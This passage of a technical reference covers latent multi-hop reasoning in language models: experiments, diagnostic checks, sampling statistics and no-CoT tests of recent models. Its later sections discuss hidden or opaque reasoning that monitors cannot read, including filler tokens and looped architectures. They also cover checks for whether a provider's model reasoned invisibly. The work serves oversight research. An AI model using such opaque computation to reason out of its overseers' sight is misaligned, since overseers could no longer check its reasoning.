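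Early in training, replacing the state usually made the model answer incorrectly. Later, it could answer correctly with the substituted state, and this ability grew alongside its accuracy on new questions. By then, the model represented an entity in much the same way regardless of which fact led to it, which explains why the first fact did not need to appear in composed examples.

The second fact is different because, in a composed question, the upper layers have to look it up from an internal representation of the entity, and they were trained to do this only with the facts in the composed examples. When the model recalls a single fact, the answer is already present at layer 5, and the remaining layers only have to turn it into an output. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple linear map could imitate those layers almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for composed questions.

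The looped model in the table runs the same four layers twice, feeding the result of the first pass into the second. Its internal representation of the intermediate entity had a cosine similarity of 0.81 to its representation of that entity when the name appeared in the input, compared with about zero in the standard model. On real facts written in ordinary language, a looped model correctly answered 79% of questions when only the second fact was new to composition, and 66% when both were.

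Looping doesn't prove this explanation, though, because it also sends the entity back through the layers where the model first stored its facts. It should therefore help just as much if the only problem were that the entity appeared in too late a layer. In a more specific experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained only the upper layers on the single facts, presenting the entity and relation as hidden states instead of words. Accuracy on the failing groups rose substantially, so the upper layers could learn the step. They may have done so by storing a second copy of each fact. In that case the two explanations largely agree: the later layers lack the facts because ordinary training on single facts never required them there.

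### Training on every token

Zhang and Chen (2026) write in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that controlled studies of this kind train models to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. To test whether this difference matters, they used two separate sets of 500 invented entities. The training text contained single facts about both sets but composed sentences about only one. The key composed questions were about the other set, so none of their intermediate entities had served as an intermediate in training.

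A standard eight-layer transformer and two existing kinds of looped model answered at most 1.2% of these questions correctly, whichever way the researchers trained them. Differences in the training sets may explain why Zhang and colleagues succeeded with looping. They used about seven composed examples for each single fact that appeared in those examples, while Zhang and Chen used two or four. Zhang and Chen cite other research in which looped models succeeded with more composed examples.

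They then built a family of looped models called Baton. Between the two passes, a Baton model converts its prediction of the intermediate entity back into the embedding of that entity's name. When trained to predict only the answer, their most reliable design for comparing the two kinds of training reached 99% accuracy and stayed there.

They also ran this design without the conversion, passing on the hidden state itself. Accuracy on the unfamiliar set stayed at about 2%, even though the first pass still predicted the right intermediate entity for at least 99.9% of the questions. Timing can't explain this failure, because both passes use the same layers and the second pass has every fact available. The model had the right entity in a form it couldn't use, which fits Shi's finding that models edited with a new fact did much better once their hidden state matched the one for reading the new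 name.

Training on every token made success less stable. Over six runs of the same design, accuracy peaked at an average of 78% and then fell to 49% by the end, with final results ranging from 14% to 86%. The model still recalled every individual fact about the unfamiliar entities. It also usually identified the intermediate entity correctly, and inserting the correct one by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so most of the decline was in the second step.

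Zhang and Chen traced the decline to the other words in the composed sentences. For example, after "the mother of this person's", the model has to guess which relation comes next. Accuracy still declined when they replaced these guesses with smoothed targets. When they stopped training on the other words in composed sentences, accuracy stayed at 99% to 100%. They don't know how learning to predict these words damages the second step.

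These were tiny models trained on a single sentence pattern, so large language models may not behave the same way. But the result shows that a model can lose the ability to answer composed questions while keeping both facts. If a later version of a model fails a composed prompt that an earlier version passed, the failure does not prove that the later version has lost either fact.

### Facts learned in an unusual way

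To rule out memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented triplets. One triplet says that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the triplets, the training data included the two-hop question and its answer. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 wordings, and the researchers tested the models on the two-hop questions.

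The models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two open models gave the right answers no higher probability than answers shuffled at random among the questions.

Taken alone, this would suggest that language models can't reason latently. But the result changed when the models got the facts in other ways:

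| Source of the two facts | Composed questions without written steps |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
| Both invented, given in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one from pretraining | About 20% correct |

The last row is the best evidence of latent reasoning. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts about fictional people, such as a person's favourite programming language, and then asked it questions that also required a real fact, such as who created that language. They used 17 sets of invented facts and 63 types of question. The model can't have memorised the answers, since no document could have linked a fictional person with the creator of a real language.

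The model recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. If it needed both facts to answer correctly, it combined them on roughly 20 / 65, or 31%, of the questions where it recalled both, which is a compositionality gap of about 69%. The experiment still clearly shows that the model can combine facts, so a large gap is compatible with real latent reasoning on the remaining questions.

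The model's success when both facts appeared in the same training document is harder to interpret, because it may have learned a direct link from the first name to the third. When facts about ten other triplets separated the two facts, accuracy fell back to chance, although the right answers remained slightly more probable than shuffled ones.

The form of the training text can matter as much as whether the facts are in it. Karmim and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model on invented biographies in which each person had one friend and one enemy. Some training passages combined two facts, such as who a person's friend was and when that friend was born. When these passages named the friend, the model later answered only 2% of new two-step questions about the people in them. When they left the friend unnamed, as the questions did, it answered 54%. Adding facts in a database format raised this to 76%.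 The model answered only about 1% of three-step questions in all these cases.

Invented facts exclude memorised answers, so a success with them is strong evidence of latent reasoning, but a failure may reflect how the model learned the facts. Balesni and colleagues trained their models briefly on a narrow set of sentences, and each intermediate entity appeared in only two single facts and at most one composed question. Pretraining presents a famous person in far more varied ways.

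### Finding the cause of a failure

Four checks can narrow down why a model failed a composed prompt. They require only the model's answers and work best in this order, since a problem found in an early check can distort the later ones.

| Check | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the one-hop and composed prompts | The answers change | Unstable recall or an awkward prompt |
| Run the first-hop prompt in several wordings | The model names the wrong singer, or different singers | The first fact is missing or weak |
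| Supply the intermediate entity in the prompt | The composed answer becomes correct | The model can use the second fact, but did not identify the entity in time or in a usable form |
| Allow written steps | The composed answer becomes correct | The model can combine the facts in writing but not latently on this prompt |

The first check is to reword the prompt, because a failure that disappears in another wording needs no deeper explanation. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Qwen3-1.7B answered 12 of the 20 composed questions correctly in one wording and 14 in another. As with matching answers, the baseline is how much the model's answers to the one-hop prompt change when that prompt is reworded.

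The first-hop prompt then shows whether the model correctly recalls the first fact the composed question depends on. If the model answers "Michael Jackson", then "Katherine" probably results from that mistake rather than from a failure to combine facts.

The experimenter can supply the intermediate entity by putting the sentence "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder" before the composed prompt. *Atoms, Not Knowledge* (2026) applies this check to facts written into a memory module attached to a language model. Supplying the entity raised the number of correct answers from 13 to 27 out of 50. The paper concludes that the model could use a fact given in the prompt but did not retrieve the intermediate fact from memory on its own. That is a reasonable interpretation of the improvement, but the model still failed 23 questions, so a missing intermediate entity was not the only problem.

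If the model names Lula after the one-hop prompt but not after the composed prompt with Wonder's name added, the wording or format of the composed prompt is probably the cause. A success on this check is less informative, because the model can ignore the description and use Wonder's name to answer the one-hop question, which it could already do.

A model can fail a two-hop question even when the prompt supplies both facts and it has nothing to recall. *Composition Collapse* tests Qwen2.5-7B on 165 questions about invented relatives, places and numbers, with all the facts in the prompt. The model answered every sub-question correctly for only 36 of these questions. Yu and colleagues report that it then failed 88.9% of those 36 main questions, though their breakdown by task adds up to 28 failures, or 78%.

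*Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar weakness on a much simpler task. The prompt gave three people's birth years, said which other people were born in the same years, and asked for the birth year of one of those other people. Only the largest models in the experiment, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, began to do better than one-in-three chance. None did so reliably, and most of the advantage disappeared when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Llama 3 8B, which did better than chance when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in the prompt, is the same size, but Meta trained it on about 15 times as much text. Training may therefore matter more than size here, though the tasks differ.

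The last check lets the model write out its reasoning. In *Composition Collapse*, this corrected 70% to 75% of the failures that remained after both knowledge checks. In those cases, the models had the facts and could combine them, but needed to generate text before answering. Filler tokens with no useful content can also help some models, so it is better to test written steps and filler separately.

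If the answer is still wrong, reading the steps may show why. The error is easier to find when the model answers a fixed sequence of questions than when it reasons freely. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models that had answered both sub-questions correctly still failed up to 18% of two-hop questions. One of its remedies is to ask the first sub-question, insert the model's answer into the second, and show the model both exchanges before asking the full question. If an error appears only in the final answer, the model was not missing a fact, but it may have misread the question, or the grading may be wrong.

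Prompts alone can't show whether the model identified an entity too late or in an unusable form, because writing "Stevie Wonder" in the prompt solves both problems. With access to the hidden states, a researcher can take the state produced by reading Wonder's name and insert it at the end of the description, one layer at a time. If this corrects the answer at the layer where the model first identified him, or at a later one, the problem was probably the form of the model's own state rather than the timing. If the insertion works only in earlier layers, the model probably identified him too late. As with the swaps described earlier, the inserted state may already contain the answer, so the researcher should also check whether "Lula" is readable in it.

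## Running the test on current models

Many of the checks described so far need a model's full next-token distribution or its hidden states. Outsiders usually have neither for the most capable models. They send a prompt through an API and get text back, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. Many of these models also reason before they answer, and the provider may show only part of that reasoning. If a model writes "the singer is Stevie Wonder" in the hidden part and then answers "Lula", its answer looks the same as one it reached by latent reasoning.

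The comparison is still possible, but the researcher has to prevent written reasoning and estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times.

### Getting an immediate answer

Some interfaces have a setting that turns reasoning off. Where there is none, instructions and worked examples can largely prevent reasoning. Subramani told GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to give the final answer as their first token, and the API reported zero reasoning tokens for all 540 samples from each model. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that a similar instruction, combined with a low setting for reasoning effort, produced no reasoning tokens in about 71,000 samples. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought.)

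Gemini 3 Pro was harder to control because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply for the model to continue and put 20 worked examples before each question, which made it reason much less often. A limit of 20 tokens per reply left little room for any reasoning that remained.

Greenblatt counted a reply as wrong if it came with reasoning. That is a cautious way to measure accuracy, but for measuring agreement it is better to discard such replies, since they don't show what the model would have answered without reasoning. If the model reasons mainly when it is unsure, though, discarding them will make it look more certain than it is. The share of discarded replies should therefore appear next to the result, separately for the composed and the one-hop prompt.

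Like SOCRATES, the test also has to exclude replies that name the intermediate entity, such as "Stevie Wonder's mother, Lula". It has to exclude replies that start with a row of dots too, because such filler can improve a model's accuracy. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) told the open model Kimi K2.5 not to reason in words and showed it examples containing meaningless filler. The model wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7% to 39.2%.

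Researchers can't prove that the model did no hidden reasoning, because they have to trust the provider's token count. An indirect check is to include a problem that the model should solve only if it is using hidden reasoning. Subramani included a short coded message with an example of how to decode it, and both models failed it on all 20 attempts.

### Estimating agreement from samples

Suppose a researcher sends each prompt 50 times and groups the answers by meaning, so that "Lula" and "Lula Mae Hardaway" count as one. The results might look like this:

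| Answer | One-hop prompt | Composed prompt | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lula | 45 (90%) | 30 (60%) | 60% |
| Katherine | 5 (10%) | 14 (28%) | 10% |
| Rose | 0 | 6 (12%) | 0% |

Adding up the smaller shares gives the overlap, here 70%. If $\hat p_i$ and $\hat q_i$ are the shares of answer $i$ after the one-hop and the composed prompt, then

$$\hat O = \sum_i \min(\hat p_i, \hat q_i),$$

which is one minus the total variation distance introduced earlier.

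These shares are only estimates. The standard error of a share $\hat q$ from $n$ independent samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}, \qquad\text{here}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{50}} \approx 0.07.$$

The 60% for "Lula" has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 50% or 70%. Halving the error takes four times as many samples. The simplest way to estimate the overlap's error is the bootstrap, which involves drawing 50 answers at random from each set, with replacement, recomputing the overlap, repeating this a thousand times and reporting the spread.

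The estimated overlap tends to be too low, and the bootstrap does not correct this. If both prompts produce two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, two sets of 50 samples will still differ by chance, and the estimated overlap will average about 92% instead of 100%. With ten equally likely answers, it will average about 76%. The rewording baseline described earlier helps if it uses the same number of samples and its answers are about as varied.

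Another measure avoids the bias. Let $M$ be the share of matching answers when each one-hop sample is paired with each composed sample. Let $W_p$ and $W_q$ be the shares of matching answers among pairs of different samples from the same prompt. Then

$$D = W_p + W_q - 2M$$

equals $\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$ on average, which is zero when the two prompts have the same distribution. In the example, $D$ is 0.816 + 0.442 − 1.136 ≈ 0.12. This measure is less intuitive than the overlap, but it allows a researcher to spend the budget on more items with fewer samples each. For an average over a dataset, 200 items with 10 samples each will usually be more informative than 40 items with 50.

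Cross-entropy, and therefore the consistency score, can't be used with sampled answers. "Rose" appeared six times after the composed prompt and never after the one-hop prompt, so its estimated one-hop probability is zero. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such answer makes the whole score minus infinity, even though an answer that never appears in 50 samples could still have a probability of up to about 6%.

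Replacing the zero with a small number does not help much. If that number is 0.01, "Rose" adds 0.55 to the cross-entropy, and if it is one in a million, "Rose" adds 1.66. Fifty samples are too few to tell which is closer to the truth, so the score would largely depend on which number the researcher chose. The Kullback-Leibler divergence has the same problem. Overlap and the Jensen-Shannon divergence stay finite even when a probability is zero.

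Sampling also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours likely tokens. At a temperature of 1, with no other restriction on the choice of tokens, the shares estimate the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures inflate the top answer's share, and at zero the model should give the same answer every time. Users cannot set the temperature for GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports almost no variation in the model's outputs, although Subramani's results show its answers vary on some hard questions.

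If all 50 replies are the same, they show the model's top answer but little about the alternatives. A researcher can then vary the worked examples between samples, using the same sets of examples for both prompts. This measures how stable the answers are when the prompt changes rather than the next-token distribution, but the comparison between the two prompts is still fair.

### Results for GPT-6 Astra

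OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and Subramani tested it that month on 24 multi-hop prompts. Four of them come close to the comparison this reference describes. All four ask for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor. The longest version identifies the city only as the capital farthest downstream on the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, and each later version replaces more of the description with a name.

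| What the prompt names | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm, his birthplace | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Astra almost certainly knows where Einstein was born, yet naming the city in the prompt raised its accuracy by 42 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming the river as well made no clear difference.

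The 20% success rate may come entirely from guessing. Most surnames have four to eleven letters, which leaves about eight plausible elements, so a random guess among them would be right about one time in eight. Four successes in 20 attempts is not clearly better than that.

Accuracy also puts limits on the overlap. If a model is right with probability $a$ on the composed prompt and $b$ on the one-hop prompt, then

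$$\min(a,b) \;\le\; O \;\le\; 1-|a-b|.$$

If the measured rates are accurate, the overlap for Einstein and Ulm is between 20% and 58%. It is 58% if Astra's wrong answers are the same after both prompts, and 20% if they never coincide. Recording every answer, not only whether it was right, would show where in this range the overlap falls.

Subramani got a different result with another pair of prompts. The shorter one asked for a physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. The longer one described sake as a country's national drink and identified the country by describing its flag. Astra was right on all 20 attempts at both versions, while Sol was right on 0% of attempts at the shorter version and 5% at the longer one. So the same model can handle two extra steps on one question with no measured loss and fail at a single extra step on another.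 The Einstein question was already much longer, which may explain the difference, but two questions are too few to tell. Subramani calls the study unsystematic, and it has no reworded prompts as a baseline.

Broader tests also show a large improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of competition mathematics without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% figure between eight minutes and an hour on a wider range of tasks. In one of these, a lookup task with chains of up to ten links, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly and the older GPT-5.5 answered 63%.

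These scores make latent reasoning more plausible in general. They don't show whether Astra uses a particular stored fact, because mathematics problems have no intermediate entity and no one-hop equivalent.

### Turning Greenblatt's dataset into a consistency test

Greenblatt's dataset from January 2026 is more systematic and does use stored facts. Most of its questions begin with a fact that yields a number, such as an element's atomic number or a person's age at death. A second template uses the number to ask a new question, such as which US state was the nth to join the union, or who won an award in the year 1900 + n. Three-hop questions add another fact, such as the state's motto.

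As noted earlier, this design leaves little room for memorised links or lucky guesses, even without the corpus search that Yang and colleagues needed.

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler is a count from 1 to 300 placed after the question. GPT-4 scored 9.7% with two hops and 3.9% with three, and every model scored at or near chance with four. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

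Scores also depend on which facts are tested. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's score with filler rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 60% to 53%.

Gemini 3 Pro may sometimes have used hidden reasoning that the service relaying its replies didn't report. Greenblatt puts the chance that this significantly inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. The model's failure on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, because written reasoning should have helped there. Raising the limit on reply length also made little difference.

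These are all measures of accuracy. To test consistency, a researcher would also need the model's immediate answers to one-hop versions of the same questions. For the question about the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium, there are two candidates:

| Prompt | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|
| Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium)? | Recall the number, add, recall the winner |
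| Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + 37)? | Add, recall the winner |
| Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1937? | Recall the winner |

The second prompt is the proper one-hop prompt because it replaces only the description. The third also removes the addition, so a difference in results between the second and third would suggest that the cause is arithmetic rather than combining facts.

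A wrong answer can help show which step failed. If a model answers the first prompt with "Pearl Buck", who won in 1938, it may have used 38, the atomic number of the element after rubidium. If it answers the other two prompts correctly, the mistake probably came from the first step. The researcher can then ask for rubidium's atomic number separately and, if the model answers 38, insert that number into the one-hop prompt.

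Greenblatt tested Opus 4.5 on the single facts, and it got 99.7% of them right. It also answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason, so missing facts explain few of its failures. But a consistency test would need the model's answer to each one-hop prompt, with the same worked examples and filler as the composed prompt.

### Why smaller models still fail

The birth-year results in *Physics of Language Models* seem to point the other way. Even its 8-billion-parameter transformers, the only models to do better than chance, scored just about 50%. After correcting for guessing, that is

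$$\frac{0.50-0.333}{1-0.333} \approx 0.25,$$

as if the models had worked out a quarter of the answers and guessed the rest. A model that could only rule out one of the three years would also score 50%.

In the study's one-hop control, a similar prompt ending in the same words stated the person's birth year directly, and every model got at least 99.1% of those questions right. The extra hop must therefore have caused most of the failure. Using cities or colleges instead of years did not help, and neither did other wordings.

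These findings are compatible with the results for current models, partly because current models are larger. Brauer and colleagues tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which have 671 billion and a trillion parameters, though they use only a small part of these for each token. The models correctly answered 61% and 69% of a set of two-hop questions without filler. One question asks for the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. Some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses, because there are so few possible letters, but the models clearly do more than guess. *Physics of Language Models* itself acknowledges that larger models may well learn the skill.

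The study tested models straight after pretraining, but the models people use have had further training, often including a lot of reasoning. The paper recommends putting examples of reasoning into the training text early, and developers of newer models may have done so.

The tasks also differ because the birth-year prompts state all the facts, while Greenblatt's questions require the model to recall them. Stating the facts should make the birth-year task easier, and it did help a large model, Opus 4.5. From memory, Opus 4.5 scored below Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions. When Greenblatt gave it tables of all the facts it needed and repeated the tables and question in the prompt, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than 75% of four-hop questions.

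A failure in an 8-billion-parameter model is weak evidence about what a much larger one can do. The same limit applies to the internal evidence in the earlier sections, most of which comes from models of about that size or smaller. A large model may combine facts in the same way but more reliably, or in a different way.

### Filler tokens and the claim of a single pass

When an ordinary transformer answers immediately, it does all the work in one pass over the prompt, even if the researcher has added filler, since the filler is part of the prompt. But the filler adds computation to that pass. Each filler token has its own hidden state at every layer, so counting to 300 gives the model hundreds of extra positions for computation between the question and the answer.

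Filler does not let a model perform more steps in sequence. A hidden state at layer 20 can use only results from lower layers, whether they come from the same token or from earlier ones, so the number of layers still limits the longest chain of steps. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a measure of this limit, based on the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written reasoning token.

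Filler should therefore not help a model that identifies Stevie Wonder too late to look up his mother, but it might help one that needs more attempts at recalling him in the early layers. Greenblatt found that models are better at adding up several separate facts than at following a chain of the same number of hops, which suggests that parallel work is easier for them.

According to Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, models from before 2024 gained nothing from filler, while Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics. Counting to 500 raised GPT-6 Astra's score on such problems by 12 percentage points, but short filler lowered its score on another test by 14.

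Brauer and colleagues looked at what happens inside DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the letter questions from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. The filler helped only when it came after the question. Using the logit lens, they found intermediate results at the filler tokens. When DeepSeek had to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, usually both numbers were present but the sum was missing.

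They also tested whether the model uses this content. For 500 pairs of addition questions, they took what later tokens can read from the filler in one run and copied it into the other. The first run's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place among the second run's candidates, and became the output 13% of the time. The filler therefore affects the answer but isn't the only thing that determines it. This experiment used one stored fact and an addition, so it doesn't show how much filler contributes when a model combines two facts about people.

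On systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order across the layers with filler as without it, but were spread over more tokens. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the process resembles the model's ordinary computation more than it resembles written reasoning. If so, filler makes the same process more reliable rather than replacing it.

It makes sense to report the prompt comparison both with and without filler. If the answers agree only with filler, the model can use the fact when it has extra tokens to process, but it may not do so when answering a short question. Greenblatt considers the results with filler the better guide to risk, because models usually have plenty of other text to process while doing this kind of reasoning. A researcher searching an open model's hidden states for Stevie Wonder should check the filler tokens as well as the end of "the singer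 of 'Superstition'".

GPT-6 Astra also complicates the idea of a single pass. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), it is a looped transformer, like some of the small models described earlier. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the use of looping. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

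Even so, Subramani suspects that looping explains much of Astra's improvement, because it gives the model another chance to retrieve facts stored in early layers. That would fit the results for those small models. But Subramani did not compare Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops, and the researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that a larger ordinary model also does more computation before each token.

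Astra's success on long chains doesn't always show that it took many steps, either. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* notes that on some long but simple tests, Astra can use statistical tricks to predict the final result without doing every step. If a looped model lets the early layers at one token read results from later loops at previous tokens, filler could add steps in sequence after all. Outsiders can't tell from the model's answers whether it does this. Redwood Research has proposed that AI companies disclose how much of this kind of hidden reasoning their architectures allow.
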